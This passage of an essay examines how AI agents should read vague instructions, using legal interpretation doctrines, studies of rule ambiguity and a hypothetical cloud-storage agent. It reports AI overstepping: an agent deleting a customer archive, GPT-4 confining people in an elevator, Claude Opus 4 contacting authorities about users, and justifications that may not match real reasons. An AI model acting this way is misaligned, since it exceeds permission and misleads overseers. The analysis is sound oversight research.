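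The main advantage for an AI agent is that recognizing an act is easier than judging its importance. Kavanaugh and Gorsuch could not agree whether Congress had clearly authorized the tariffs, but they would easily have agreed whether an agent had made a gift. The principal also benefits, because the Uniform Act's standard form has people initial each listed power separately, so they have to think about gifts before they allow them. A company could do the same when it sets up an agent by providing a separate switch for each power.

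Lists have gaps, though. *Heir Sues Agent For Adding Beneficiaries To Bank Accounts* (2001) reports a Nebraska dispute over a nephew who held his aunt's power of attorney. He arranged for more than $600,000 of her bank deposits to pass on her death to himself and other nephews and nieces, although her will left her estate to her sister and others. Most states already barred agents from making gifts without specific permission, but it was unclear whether he had made a gift, because no money would pass until the aunt died. The Uniform Act avoids that argument by listing changes of beneficiary separately from gifts.

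### A list for the storage agent

For the storage company, the list could be quite short. Unless an instruction names the act and what it applies to, the agent may not:

1. delete files that have no working backup, except temporary files that a program can make again;
2. delete backups, encryption keys or the record of its own actions;
3. create or change a rule that deletes files automatically;
4. give anyone outside the company access to its data;
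5. sign, extend or cancel a contract;
6. pass its access to another agent, or widen its own.

The first item protects the archive, and the fifth protects the storage contract. The agent can still delete the temporary files and move the logs without asking. The third item is there for the same reason the Uniform Act lists beneficiaries. Without it, an agent that set the archive to expire in 90 days might conclude that the first item did not apply, because it had deleted nothing today. The sixth item addresses the hat company's problem.

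Two more provisions are worth copying. In Utah, even an express grant of power doesn't let an agent do something that another agreement covering the property prohibits. Under the same rule, an instruction to delete the archive wouldn't override a legal hold on it. Following Texas, the company could also bar the AI agent from moving data to a storage service sold by the agent's developer, unless an instruction specifically allows it.

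An agent that handles email or payroll would need a different list. Developers could supply a standard list for each kind of work and let companies change it, much as a state supplies the list for powers of attorney and each principal decides which powers to grant.

The agent would still have to read its instructions sensibly. Moving the pictures on the company's live website to the slowest class of storage is not on the list, and the company could reverse it, but the site might have no pictures for hours. The agent should not move them, because the company obviously wants its website to work.

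## The case for settling ambiguity in advance

A list of reserved powers settles a few questions before the agent starts work. The company could also test its instruction for wording that people understand differently, rewrite those parts, tell the agent how to interpret whatever stays unclear, and make it keep records that somebody can check. On this view, the amount of latitude matters less than the rules and procedures around it. An agent with broad permission to delete, but which works from a well-tested instruction and explains each doubtful step, could be safer than one with narrow powers whose limits nobody can state.

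### Written principles without courts

Developers already train models on written principles. *Statutory Construction and Interpretation for Artificial Intelligence* (He, Nadeem and colleagues, 2025) examines one such method, Constitutional AI, which the AI company Anthropic introduced in 2022. It starts with a model that follows instructions, including harmful ones. The model answers a harmful request, and a second copy criticizes the answer using a randomly chosen principle, such as preferring what a wise and ethical person would say. The first copy then revises its answer, and after several rounds the developer trains a new model on the revisions. In a second phase, a judge model compares pairs of answers and picks the one that better fits a randomly chosen principle, and those choices guide further training.

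In He et al.'s analogy, writing the principles is like making law, critiquing and comparing answers is like deciding cases, and training is like enforcement. To help them stay consistent, human judges follow precedent, rank federal law above state law, share canons (rules of thumb for reading legal texts), and can strike down a criminal law that is too vague to guide anyone. The critic and judge models in the original method have no equivalent. One of them might count only physical injury as "harm" in one case and include hurt feelings in the next, and the new model learns from both decisions.

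To show how much depends on interpretation, He and colleagues put GPT-4 in charge of an imaginary elevator under Isaac Asimov's fictional laws of robotics. The first law forbids a robot from injuring a human or, through inaction, letting one come to harm. After being told of a deadly virus and a lockdown, GPT-4 shut a couple in the elevator for their safety. Sixteen hours later, with one of them crying, it still kept the doors closed, though it proposed contacting the building's management.

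Anthropic reported that its model Claude Opus 4 sometimes tried to contact the authorities about users it judged egregiously immoral. *Statutory Construction & Interpretation for AI*, by Nadeem, He and colleagues, suggests a similar explanation for this behavior. One of Anthropic's principles favored responses that are "less risky for humanity in the long run", and reporting a fraud is one way to comply. The explanation is plausible but unproven, and the paper concedes that a causal link is hard to draw.

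### Measuring disagreement

He and colleagues look for unclear rules by measuring how often reasonable interpreters disagree. Each interpreter reads a conversation and decides whether the AI's response complied with a rule. If a share p of them say yes, the disagreement score is the entropy of their answers:

−p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

A unanimous panel scores 0 and an evenly divided one scores 1. With five interpreters, a 4–1 split scores 0.72 and a 3–2 split scores 0.97. The storage company could tell five models that its agent had deleted the customer archive and ask whether "clean up our cloud storage" allowed that. A high score would give the company a reason to rewrite the instruction, but a low score would be less informative, because five models that all wrongly approved the deletion would also score 0.

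For their own test, He and colleagues had five open models judge real chatbot conversations against 56 rules adapted from Anthropic's original principles. For 20 of the rules, at least one judge dissented in more than half of the conversations. The judges disagreed most often, 94 percent of the time, on a rule that required a response to "clearly recognize" a right to equality and fair treatment. This is probably because most conversations have nothing to do with equality. A judge asked whether a cake recipe complies could reasonably answer either way.

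These judges are mid-sized models, well behind the best of late 2026, but stronger models have disagreed as well. In *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models*, Zhang, Sleight and colleagues (2025) had three leading models of the time judge whether responses complied with OpenAI's published rules. Any two agreed in only 68 to 77 percent of cases. The study also supports treating disagreement as a warning sign. Where OpenAI's five models responded most differently to a request, the judges faulted all five in 9.7 percent of cases, compared with 0.7 percent where the responses were most alike. The researchers designed the requests to force a choice between competing values, so everyday requests would presumably cause less trouble.

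### Telling the interpreter how to read

One remedy is to leave the rule unchanged and add a method of interpretation to the judge's prompt. He et al. tried twelve such methods. Under the "narrow" method, the judge keeps to the ordinary meaning of the words and may not guess at their purpose. Under the "broad" one, it considers what a reasonable designer of the rule wanted to achieve. The other ten are adapted from canons in a book by Justice Scalia and the legal writer Bryan Garner. For example, "negative implication" means treating whatever a list leaves out as deliberately excluded, and "harmonization" means reading the parts of a rule so that they don't conflict.

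The five judges applied each method to the five rules that had divided them most, over 5,000 conversations. The table gives their average disagreement.

| What the response must do | No method | Best method | Worst method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recognize a right to equality | 0.81 | 0.55 (negative implication) | 0.79 (narrow) |
| Show a desire solely for humanity's benefit | 0.76 | 0.57 (no surplus words) | 0.71 (several) |
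| Be flexible and prefer human control | 0.64 | 0.43 (negative implication) | 0.67 (omitted case) |
| Minimize assumptions about the user | 0.59 | 0.40 (broad, harmonization) | 0.55 (negative implication) |
| Show caution and conservative judgment | 0.56 | 0.42 (harmonization) | 0.57 (consistent usage) |

Choosing a method usually helped, but even the best one left plenty of disagreement. No method was best on every rule, and negative implication did best on two and worst on another. A few combinations did slightly worse than no method, but the differences were small enough to be due to chance.

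A method can also create disagreement about cases that were clear before. For the rule about humanity's benefit, He and colleagues found that with eleven of the twelve methods, disagreement rose more on average where the judges had been unanimous than it fell where they had been divided. Overall disagreement still fell, because the judges had been unanimous in only about one conversation in seven.

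Permitting fewer methods can increase disagreement, although he and his colleagues reason that it can't, at least if models follow the methods correctly. If ten of twelve interpreters agree and the company keeps only four, including both dissenters, the ten-to-two majority becomes an even split.

Leaving the method open also influences the reading. When no method was specified, all five judges leaned toward broad readings on average, although most of them read a few rules narrowly. A storage agent with the same tendency may be quicker than its principal to decide that deleting something serves the purpose of lowering the bill.

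Georgetown Law's *A Guide to Reading Interpreting and Applying Statutes* (2026) warns students that for each canon supporting an interpretation there is often an opposite one. An agent that chose a canon after seeing the result each one gave could justify almost anything, so the company should choose the method beforehand. There is some evidence that committing to a method of interpretation constrains people. *Traditional and Computational Canons*, an article in the Harvard Journal of Law & Technology, suggests that judges who claim to follow a text's meaning generally try to, if imperfectly.

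Kolt, Caputo and colleagues (2026), in *Legal Alignment for Safe and Ethical AI*, want AI systems to use legal methods both to decide what to do and to judge compliance. In their example, a user asks an AI system to unmask the owners of anonymous social media accounts from public information, and the system's standing instructions say only "respect privacy". The system would look at how similar past cases were resolved and consider what the phrase was meant to protect. Kolt and colleagues suggest training models on examples of legal reasoning, testing whether they apply that reasoning to ambiguous rules, and requiring them to justify their interpretations of instructions that affect safety. They propose a research program and report no experiments. Two of them also worked on the paper by He and colleagues, so the two papers do not support the idea independently.

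The storage company could easily try using precedent. It could keep a record of past decisions, such as "kept the 2021 invoices because the auditors may ask for them", and tell the agent to treat similar files the same way unless it can point to a relevant difference.

### Rewriting the rule

He and his colleagues also tried rewording the rules themselves. This time a single judge model simulated twelve interpreters by applying each one's method in turn, and a smaller model generated candidate wordings for the five rules on which the interpreters disagreed most.

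In the simpler version, the small model saw a rule and three conversations the interpreters had disagreed about, then wrote ten revisions of the rule. The program kept the revision that caused the least disagreement on a separate set of hard conversations. It repeated the process with that revision for up to ten rounds, stopping once a round brought almost no improvement. The other version used reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding good results. Four fifths of the reward depended on agreement among the interpreters and one fifth on staying close to the original wording.

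On 5,000 new conversations, the best revisions cut average disagreement from 0.27–0.41 to 0.02–0.10. That is a much larger improvement than the interpretive methods made, but the tests aren't directly comparable because they used different rules and panels. The same judge model also scored the revisions in both training and the final test, so other readers might agree less.

Interpreters can easily agree on a revised rule if the revision is free to change the rule's meaning. The simpler version turned a rule about minimizing long-term risks to humanity into a demand that every response include "at least one original, sustainable, and safety-promoting song or rhyme", and interpreters can easily agree on whether a response contains a song. Seven people checked the revisions, and a majority thought the simpler version had kept the meaning of only one rule in five. They accepted all five revisions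 from a model that had trained on all the rules together.

Even the accepted revisions may have changed the rules more than they seem to. One rule originally required a response to "discourage and oppose" torture and slavery, while the revision says it must not "promote or condone" them. A cake recipe does nothing to oppose torture, so it arguably breaks the original rule but clearly satisfies the revision. Three of the five accepted revisions replace a duty with a ban in this way, so some of the gain probably comes from requiring less of the response. He and colleagues acknowledge that their process makes judgments more consistent but does not guarantee that those judgments match what the rule's author intended.

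They also revised rules one at a time, but rules in a long document can conflict with each other. *Detecting Inconsistencies in Model Specifications with LLM-as-Verifier Reasoning* (2026) reports an automated search of 405 rules from OpenAI's published document. The search found 13 possible conflicts for about $56, and people confirmed five. In one, a model must obey local law and must also tell users when the law makes it omit something, but a local law could forbid telling them. A company could run a similar check on its own policies if someone reviews the results.

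### The storage instruction, revised

Here is one way the company could revise "Clean up our cloud storage and bring the bill down":

> Lower our monthly cloud storage bill. Delete temporary files that a program can recreate, and move files that nobody has opened for 90 days to cheaper storage. Do not delete customer records. List anything else you would delete, with the monthly saving, and leave it in place.

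This settles most of the original questions. The customer archive moves to cheaper storage and stays there. The old logs move too, and the list of reserved powers still protects the storage contract.

But suppose an analyst exported the customer list to a spreadsheet in March and saved it in a temporary folder. Apparently the agent should both delete the spreadsheet, because a program can export the list again, and keep it, because it contains customer records. "Make again" is also ambiguous. A new export would have the same columns, but it would list today's customers, and the analyst may have needed March's.

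The company could add that the agent should keep a file whenever two parts of the instruction conflict, but that works only if the agent notices the conflict. An agent that takes "customer records" to mean the official database, and not somebody's spreadsheet, will see no conflict and delete the spreadsheet.

### Cases nobody foresaw

A panel of models might well have disagreed about the spreadsheet, but only if someone had thought to include a spreadsheet in the test. No list of test cases will be complete, and more detailed rules bring diminishing returns.

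*Escaping the Agreement Trap* (O'Herlihy and Català, 2026) measured how much ambiguity remained as rules became more detailed, using decisions from Reddit, where volunteer moderators remove posts that break a community's rules. An AI auditor checked 37,286 decisions from one large community against three versions of the same rules. Given only the rules' titles, the auditor judged that the rules could also have supported the opposite decision in 18.2 percent of cases. Adding short descriptions and examples reduced that to 8.8 percent. The full text, with exceptions and worked cases that moderators had refined for more than a decade, reduced it only to 7.4 percent, and brought no further improvement for decisions to remove a post.

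Technical standards have gaps too. *Can LLMs help find Ambiguities in Protocol Specifications?* (2026) examines documents that define how devices exchange messages. A formal notation sets out which messages are valid, and prose explains how the receiver should handle them. The notation allows so many combinations that the prose inevitably misses some. Even engineers can't close every gap in a standard, so a manager's four sentences about storage will certainly leave some open.

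Like Justice Kagan, He and colleagues accept that broad wording can be sensible, but they argue that it is riskier where no institution corrects misreadings. Kolt and colleagues reply that all rules in ordinary language are ambiguous, including the ones developers already use, and that law at least has partial remedies. Those are fair answers to anyone who expects rules to be complete, but they also mean the agent will still have some interpreting to do. For the storage company, the Reddit figures suggest writing a few sentences of explanation and examples rather than spending weeks on exceptions.

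### Following the words too closely

Precise wording can also encourage an agent to follow the words of an instruction without regard to its purpose. O'Herlihy and Català note that very specific policies can create loopholes, and say that Reddit keeps its rules flexible partly for that reason.

The revised storage instruction has this problem. The company keeps a copy of its main database for emergencies. Nobody has opened it for 90 days because there hasn't been an emergency, so the instruction requires the agent to move it to cheaper storage. If that storage takes a day to return a file, the company could be offline for a day when it needs the copy. The original instruction was vaguer and never mentioned 90 days, so it would have given the agent less reason to make this mistake.

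Kolt and colleagues hope to prevent literalism by having AI systems reason about rules as a conscientious lawyer or judge would. They point out that professional rules forbid lawyers to make frivolous claims and that judges are supposed to avoid absurd readings. They would also like AI systems to treat the law as a standard for their own conduct, not merely as a set of penalties to avoid. They admit that this approach depends on how well AI systems can reason about law, and it is still more a goal than a worked-out method.

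As a simpler precaution, the company could state the purpose next to the rule: "The aim is to pay less without making anything we rely on slower or harder to recover." The agent can then see that moving the emergency copy would defeat that purpose. But stating the purpose brings back some of the discretion that the precise wording removed, because the agent has to judge what the company relies on.

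### Procedures for the choices that remain

Caputo describes the tension between using government agencies' expertise and keeping them to their purpose as a trade-off between capability and alignment. Administrative law manages this trade-off partly through procedures, most of which have a plausible equivalent for an AI agent.

Congress must give an agency an "intelligible principle" to guide it. "Improve our storage" would give the storage agent hardly any principle, but "pay less without losing anything we may need" gives it a usable one. Caputo also suggests that people keep some decisions for themselves or closely supervise any AI that helps with them, such as decisions about the level at which an AI system counts as critically dangerous and about the military use of autonomous AI. The company might decide for itself how long to keep customer records and let the agent apply that decision.

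Before making a rule, an agency usually has to publish a proposal and consider comments from the people the rule would affect, who often know things that the agency doesn't. A day before acting, the storage agent could similarly post its plan where the finance, legal and engineering teams will see it. The analyst could then speak up about the March spreadsheet.

Agencies must also consider the evidence and give reasons. Courts can check whether an agency did so even when they lack the expertise to judge whether its decision was right. Similarly, a supervisor who knows less than the agent about which class of storage is best can still check whether the agent looked for a backup, a retention policy and a legal hold. For the spreadsheet, the agent might record: "I read 'make again' as requiring the same contents. A new export would list today's customers, so I kept the file. A saved copy of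 the March database would change this." The supervisor can correct that reading, and the correction can go into the file of past decisions.

Caputo suggests that a person should approve very large changes. For example, an AI system that decides how to divide a developer's safety testing among different risks would explain its choices and need human approval for any huge shift.

These procedures take time, and an agent that posted a notice before deleting every temporary file would be of little use. The company could require notices only for steps it can't reverse, and recorded reasons only where the agent saw more than one plausible reading of its instructions. That would miss any ambiguity the agent didn't notice, so the supervisor should also check a sample of the steps the agent considered routine.

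### Reasons that may not be the real ones

Courts require an agency to give its true reasons for a decision, not a justification it thought of later. This rule is hard to enforce with a person and perhaps harder with a model, which can write a convincing explanation for almost any choice. Coan and Surden (2025) warn judges and officials that an AI system's confident legal analysis can hide the value choices it made. The storage agent's note about the spreadsheet might give a sound reason that had nothing to do with why the agent kept the file.

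Caputo is fairly optimistic because researchers can monitor the reasoning a model writes out before it answers and study its internal workings. These methods may eventually reveal more about a model's reasons than anyone can learn about an official's motives. Kolt and colleagues, including Caputo, are more cautious, writing that such methods are often unreliable and don't adequately capture the reasons for a system's outputs. They still favor requiring justifications, because a reviewer can at least test a justification against the rules.

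That check can be unreliable too. O'Herlihy and Català gave their AI auditor the same 100 moderation decisions 1,000 times each and asked whether the rules supported them. In 44 cases, the auditor accepted the decision in at least a tenth of the runs and rejected it in at least a tenth. This figure overstates the usual problem, because the auditor was a small model and they had chosen half of the cases for their unstable earlier verdicts. It is still a good reason not to rely on a single automated verdict about a doubtful case.

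The company can test some of the agent's stated reasons by experiment. Suppose the agent says it deleted a folder because a backup existed. The company can run the agent again on a copy of the account with the backup removed. If the agent still deletes the folder and again mentions a backup, its stated reason can't be trusted. If it keeps the folder, the backup probably did matter. The company can't test every decision this way, but it could test a few kinds of deletion before giving the agent access to the real account.

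## Does the size of an action change what an instruction permits?

However well the storage company prepares, its AI agent will sometimes come across a large step that fits an instruction written without that step in mind. A reviewer who accepts any reasonable reading would treat it like a small step, while a clear-permission rule would stop the agent from taking it. A reviewer who wants the best reading has to decide whether a sentence that allows small steps of some kind already excludes, in ordinary English, much larger ones.

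If ordinary English excludes large steps that nobody mentioned, an AI agent that has learned the language well should avoid them without a special rule. If the limit comes from somewhere else, the people who train or instruct the agent have to teach it that limit separately.

### A babysitter with a credit card

In *Biden v. Nebraska*, the student debt case, Justice Barrett imagined a parent who leaves young children with a babysitter for the weekend, hands over a credit card and says, "Make sure the kids have fun." The babysitter takes them to an out-of-town amusement park, where they spend two days on rollercoasters and a night in a hotel. Barrett granted that the trip might fit the words literally, but she thought it "highly doubtful" that it fit a reasonable understanding of them. In her view, the instruction covers ice cream or a movie, and a parent willing to allow such a big trip would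 say so more clearly.

Other clues could change her answer, even though the instruction itself stays the same. The parent might have left tickets to the park on the counter, pointed out the suitcases or mentioned a budget of $2,000. The babysitter might have taken the children on such trips before, or might be their grandparent.

Barrett is a textualist, meaning she thinks judges should apply a statute's words as an ordinary reader would understand them. She used the babysitter example to defend the major questions doctrine on those terms. No other justice joined her opinion. Beau Baumann observed in Notice & Comment, a blog on administrative law, that her account depends on the empirical claim that people don't authorize their agents to do high-stakes things without saying so clearly.

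Sunstein's essay *The Major Questions Doctrine*, which has the same title as Levin's article, gives an older example from the philosopher Ludwig Wittgenstein. Someone says "Shew the children a game" and then objects when the listener teaches them to gamble with dice. The objection can be fair even if the speaker had not thought about dice beforehand. The example illustrates an unspoken limit that has little to do with size. A game of dice is no bigger than a game of snap, and the speaker objects because gambling is unsuitable for children.

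### Gorsuch's reply

Justice Gorsuch replied to Barrett in the Supreme Court's 2026 tariff ruling that children do have fun on rollercoasters and in hotels, so nothing in the meaning of "fun" excludes the trip to the amusement park. He contrasted this with another of Barrett's examples, a criminal law that punishes anyone who "drew blood in the streets", which nobody would apply to a surgeon who opens a patient's vein to save his life. "Drew blood" has one meaning for violence and another for medicine, and any reader can tell which one a criminal law uses, but "fun" has no second meaning that leaves out amusement parks.

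Gorsuch thinks a norm about delegated power rules out the trip. The babysitter acts for the parents, and one might expect a clear statement from them before the babysitter does anything extraordinary. To isolate this norm, he kept the wording of the instruction and changed the relationship. If one parent leaves the children with the other, the trip might well be fine. In a kibbutz or other community that raises its children collectively, it is not obvious that even a babysitter would be doing anything wrong.

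The same reasoning can apply to the storage instruction. If the manager had told a co-owner of the company to "clean up our cloud storage" and the co-owner had deleted the customer archive, few people would say the co-owner lacked permission, even if they thought the deletion was a mistake.

Barrett replied that she had never claimed, as Gorsuch implied, that common sense alone explained the Court's decisions. In her view, a reader also knows the background conventions of the law and the structure of the government. Because Article I of the Constitution gives Congress the legislative power, a reasonable reader expects Congress to make the biggest policy decisions itself. She suggested that she and Gorsuch might disagree only about how clear the permission has to be.

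Gorsuch considers this the same as his own rule, because the skepticism comes from Article I and not from the statute's words. He also complains that Barrett offered no evidence about what people expect when they read different delegations. Sunstein partly agrees, doubting that principles of ordinary language are enough to justify the doctrine, and thinks Barrett probably needs Article I as well.

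Whether the convention about delegated power is part of an instruction's meaning or an addition to it matters fairly little for a judge, who can treat it as either. It matters more for an AI agent, which might learn what "fun" covers without learning what babysitters may do.

### Does a costly mistake make words less clear?

Wurman defends the doctrine with a different argument about language. He reasons that people usually speak clearly when they hand over important decisions, so vague words are probably not meant to hand over any. He and Barrett both cite a survey of congressional staff in which more than 60 percent thought that drafters typically intend Congress, not government agencies, to settle important policy questions.

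Wurman also draws on the legal scholar Ryan Doerfler, who argues that calling a statute clear is, in effect, claiming to know what it means. People are supposedly more reluctant to claim to know something when a mistake would have serious consequences. If so, a sentence could be clear enough to authorize a small step but not a large one.

Philosophers have long illustrated the point about knowledge with a story about a bank. Bob and his wife want to deposit money on a Friday, but the lines are long. Bob says he knows the bank will be open on Saturday, because he was there on a Saturday two weeks ago. Many philosophers say he does know this if the deposit can wait, but not if an important check will bounce unless the money is in the account by Monday.

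Tobia, Walters and Slocum, in *Major Questions, Common Sense?* (2024), tested the story on the public. They registered their hypotheses and main analyses in advance, so they could not choose them to suit the results. Each of the 469 people in the analysis read either a low-stakes or a high-stakes version. Bob's claim to know was accepted by 95 percent of those who read the low-stakes version and 86 percent of those who read the high-stakes one. A stricter question, which let people answer that Bob only thought he knew, produced a similar drop, from 78 to 66 percent.

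The participants then read that Bob's wife had looked up the bank's policy online. Each participant saw one of four rules, ranging from a plain one ("The bank is open on Saturdays") to a vague one about regular business hours. They said whether the rule made clear that the bank was open on Saturday, and the stakes made no detectable difference to their answers for any of the four rules.

Doerfler objected, through Wurman, that Bob is the one with something to lose, so the question should be whether the rule is clear to him. Tobia and colleagues asked that in a follow-up study of 445 people and again found no effect of the stakes. For the vague rule, 59 percent thought it would be unclear to Bob when the stakes were low and 61 percent when they were high. For a rule that stated only that the bank was closed on Sundays, the share fell from 38 percent at low stakes to 29 percent at high stakes,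 the opposite of what Wurman's argument implies. Only about 55 people read each rule at each level of stakes, so that drop could easily be chance, and the study could also have missed a modest effect in the other direction.

The bank's rules also describe opening hours rather than give anyone permission to act. The study is therefore good evidence against the general claim that high stakes make words unclear, but only indirect evidence about instructions. Tobia and colleagues note that even if the general claim is true, Wurman's argument has a gap, because an unclear statute doesn't by itself show that the government agency should lose. Under *Chevron*, ambiguity was a reason for courts to accept the agency's reading.

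High stakes may have more effect on what people are willing to do. In an experiment by Alexander Dinges and Julia Zakkou, which Tobia and colleagues describe, people imagined that they had proofread a joint paper three times and told their partner, Hannah, that they knew it had no typos left. Hannah then told them something new and asked whether they stood by the claim. When she said only that she liked the Backstreet Boys, 94 percent said they did. The figure was 76 percent when she said her scholarship depended on the grade, and 42 percent when she said she had found typos in papers they had carefully proofread before.

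Tobia and colleagues suspect that standing by a claim is partly a decision about how to act. Hannah's scholarship gives her partner a good reason to reread the paper, but no new information about it. Similarly, the value of the customer archive may be a reason for the storage agent to ask before deleting anything, but it doesn't change what "clean up" means.

### Pizza, rollercoasters and an alligator

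Tobia and colleagues also tested Barrett's babysitter example. They accept that people often don't take words literally. A mother who tells a child with a small cut "you are not going to die," for example, is not promising immortality. But Barrett needs a much stronger claim. As they reconstruct it, people who have no further clues understand a general instruction to allow only the most reasonable ways of carrying it out.

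In this study, also registered in advance, 475 people read that a parent had hired a babysitter from Saturday morning to Sunday night and told the babysitter, "Use this credit card to make sure the kids have fun this weekend." Each person read one of five endings, said whether the babysitter had followed or violated the instruction, and rated how reasonable the response was from 1 to 7. The follow-up study repeated the questions and recorded who had children.

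| What the babysitter does | Violated the instruction | Reasonableness | Violated (follow-up) | Violated (follow-up, parents only) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Buys the children pizza and ice cream and rents a movie to watch together | 0% | 6.84 | 0% | 0% |
| Plays card games with them and doesn't use the credit card | 49% | 5.83 | 30% | 26% |
| Takes them to an amusement park and a hotel | 8% | 4.68 | 8% | 7% |
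| Rents a movie and watches it alone | 89% | 3.32 | 81% | 79% |
| Hires an entertainer who brings a live alligator to the house | 10% | 3.12 | 21% | 18% |

The size of the action seems to have mattered very little. The participants clearly thought the trip was a less sensible response than pizza, but more than nine in ten said that it followed the instruction. They thought the alligator was much less sensible, but nine in ten in the first study said that it followed the instruction too. The movie that the babysitter watched alone drew by far the most objections, though it probably cost only a few dollars, far less than the trip.

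Tobia and colleagues conclude that ordinary people read general instructions broadly. They suggest that if judges wanted to follow ordinary usage, the evidence would favor something close to the reverse of the major questions doctrine. They don't recommend that change, and leave open whether the Constitution justifies the doctrine.

Tobia and colleagues also looked for an explanation by asking two further questions, one about the instruction's literal meaning and one about its purpose. Judgments about violation followed the literal meaning more closely (a correlation of 0.67, where 1 would be a perfect match) than the purpose (0.49). Ratings of reasonableness correlated with purpose at 0.63. They call this analysis exploratory, but it fits the table. The alligator was fun for the children, so it fit the instruction's literal meaning, even if a sensible parent would not have had it in mind.

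Some details of the experiment probably made people more lenient. Barrett's parent hands over the card and separately asks the babysitter to make sure the children have fun, whereas the parent in the study says "use this credit card". That wording makes spending seem more welcome, and it may explain why so many people thought a weekend of card games violated the instruction. Every version also ended by saying that the children had fun. An agent has to decide before it knows the outcome, and people might have judged the alligator differently if they hadn't been told how the weekend went.

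None of the five endings involved lasting harm, either. The children came home from the amusement park, and the parent was out a few hundred dollars. If the babysitter had sold the family piano to pay for a magician, more people might have called it a violation, but we can't tell from the study how many more. In its potential for lasting harm, the archive case is closer to selling the piano than to the amusement park trip.

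### Who should judge, and what to ask them

The law professor Josh Blackman thought parents might see the matter differently. In *Major Questions Or Lax Parents?*, a post on the law professors' blog The Volokh Conspiracy, he asks whether readers would let a babysitter take their children on such a trip without express authorization. In the follow-up study, 7 percent of parents and 10 percent of people who had hired a babysitter said the trip violated the instruction. Both groups were small. Only about 34 parents can have read about the trip, so the 7 percent is two or three people. Still, a result that low would be very unlikely if most parents agreed with Barrett.

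Tobia and colleagues also reject the objection in principle, because the parent is the instruction's author and a textualist cares how its readers understand it. That is a good answer for statutes but a weaker one for an AI agent, which is supposed to find out what its particular principal wants. If an agent took the children to the park and the parent was angry, citing a survey of the public probably wouldn't satisfy the parent. Blackman's question also differs from the one in the study, since a parent could say that the babysitter followed the instruction and still never hire that babysitter again.

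Wurman objected that asking about a violation practically forced people to consider only the literal words, and he proposed other questions. Tobia and colleagues tried two of them in the follow-up. They found that 85 percent said yes when asked whether the instruction authorized the trip, but only 57 percent did when asked whether an ordinary person would understand the instruction to allow it.

Tobia and colleagues stress that this is still a majority, and suggest that people may not imagine an "ordinary person" as a strict reader of texts. But the drop is large, and the last question is arguably the closest to Barrett's, since she was asking how a reasonable listener would take the parent's words. The public's divided answers to that question don't show that common sense plainly excludes the trip, but they make the public look much less permissive than the 8 percent figure does.

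The answers also cast doubt on Gorsuch's assumption that the trip seems out of bounds to many Americans because norms about babysitters are so deeply rooted. Most people said that the parent had authorized it. This need not defeat his legal argument, which depends on Article I, but it does suggest that a developer shouldn't expect users to share an unspoken rule against large steps.

Ilya Somin, another law professor who defends the doctrine, admitted in The Volokh Conspiracy's *Of Babysitters and Major Questions* that the 8 percent surprised him and counted against his view. He doubted that parenthood could explain the result, since most American adults have had children. But he also thought the example was a poor test, because a babysitter who looks after children alone for a whole weekend already has sweeping authority, and probably the parents' trust, so a trip adds little to that authority.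 The trip may not add much to the cost either. Somin estimated the sitter's pay at $720 to $900 for 36 hours, at $20 to $25 an hour, and the hotel and tickets at perhaps $200 to $300. He would like surveys to test many kinds of vague instructions, including some given to agents whom the principal has no special reason to trust.

Somin's explanation suggests a mistake AI agents could make. When parents leave a babysitter alone with their children for a weekend, people may reasonably infer that the parents trust the babysitter's judgment. A storage agent might infer the same from having a password that opens every folder. But companies often grant broad access simply because narrower permissions take time to set up, and such access is much weaker evidence of trust.

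Squitieri, in *Placing Legal Context in Context*, argues that the survey is irrelevant because textualists have traditionally treated "ordinary meaning" mainly as a legal concept. When the Supreme Court decided that tomatoes were vegetables for the purposes of an 1883 tariff, it weighed legal arguments rather than surveying shoppers. In his view, Barrett's reasonable reader is also a legal construct, one who knows the Constitution, so it doesn't matter how real people answer questions about babysitters. But he acknowledges that Barrett, when she was a professor, wrote that whether such rules of interpretation capture ordinary usage is an empirical question, and that the textualist case for them is weaker if they don't.

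In reply to an earlier draft of Squitieri's essay, Tobia and colleagues argued that trained lawyers disagree fiercely about how much Congress may delegate, so a reader who knows all the relevant law could reach almost any conclusion. A judge could then pass off a personal view as the ordinary reader's. Squitieri thinks Barrett's reader draws the wrong conclusion from the Constitution. He argues that presidents also take part in lawmaking, because they can recommend and veto bills, so we should expect them to sometimes win broad powers for their government agencies.

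This dispute matters less for the storage company, whose instructions aren't governed by Article I of the Constitution. The people who instruct its agent write ordinary English, and most have never heard of the major questions doctrine. How they use words is therefore better evidence of what an instruction to an AI agent means than of what a statute means. The company does have its own counterpart to legal context, such as a retention policy, but the agent has to be able to see it.

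### What an agent would learn from ordinary usage

The babysitter study asks separately whether an action is within an instruction and whether it is reasonable, since the two judgments are easy to confuse. They match for the pizza but differ almost completely for the alligator.

Developers often train models on people's ratings. Suppose a developer shows raters a session in which the storage agent deletes the customer archive and asks whether the agent followed the instruction to clean up. If the raters think like the people in the study, most may well say yes, because deleting old files is one way to clean up. Their answers would accurately reflect ordinary usage, but they would not teach the agent to leave the archive alone.

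An agent trained only on people's answers in these studies might even learn the wrong lesson, because in both studies more people said that a weekend of card games violated the instruction than said that hiring the alligator did. The agent would score better for hiring the alligator than for leaving the credit card unused. At the storage company, an agent that moved the logs, kept the archive and reported what it had left undone might get lower ratings than one that deleted everything old.

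An AI agent would learn one useful limit from the same answers, because ordinary readers seem to notice disloyalty much more readily than excess. At least eight in ten people in each study saw a violation when the babysitter spent the money on a private movie, even though nobody had forbidden it. Raters would probably also object if the storage agent used the company's budget to benefit its own developer. Agency law similarly forbids an agent to exploit a vague instruction for its own gain.

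A capable model has probably read enough about families to predict that many parents would want a phone call before an overnight trip. But it may not treat that prediction as a limit on what it does. Training would have to reward restraint, for instance by asking raters both whether the agent's action followed the instruction and whether it was reasonable. The wording of those questions could affect their answers, as it did in the amusement park example.

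## When should an agent ask instead of guessing?

A storage agent may well predict that the company would want to hear about the customer archive before it is deleted. Whether the agent should ask is a separate matter, which depends on how sure the agent is, how much harm a mistake would do, and how much of someone's time the question would take. A simple model makes this trade-off exact.

### The ask-or-act model

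Suppose the agent thinks there is a probability p that its principal wants a certain step. If the agent takes the step, the principal gains g if they wanted it and loses L if they didn't. Asking first reduces the principal's payoff by c, mostly because it takes their time, and we assume for now that they always answer correctly. The agent can also stop, which has a payoff of zero.

Acting is worth pg − (1 − p)L on average. Asking is worth pg − c, because the agent then takes the step only if the principal wants it, but the burden of the question, c, applies either way. Asking is therefore better when the expected loss from a wrong guess, (1 − p)L, is greater than c.

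Here are the values for an agent that is 95 percent sure, with a gain of 10 and a question that costs 2:

| | Small possible loss (L = 20) | Large possible loss (L = 10,000) |
|---|---|---|
| Acting | 8.5 | −490.5 |
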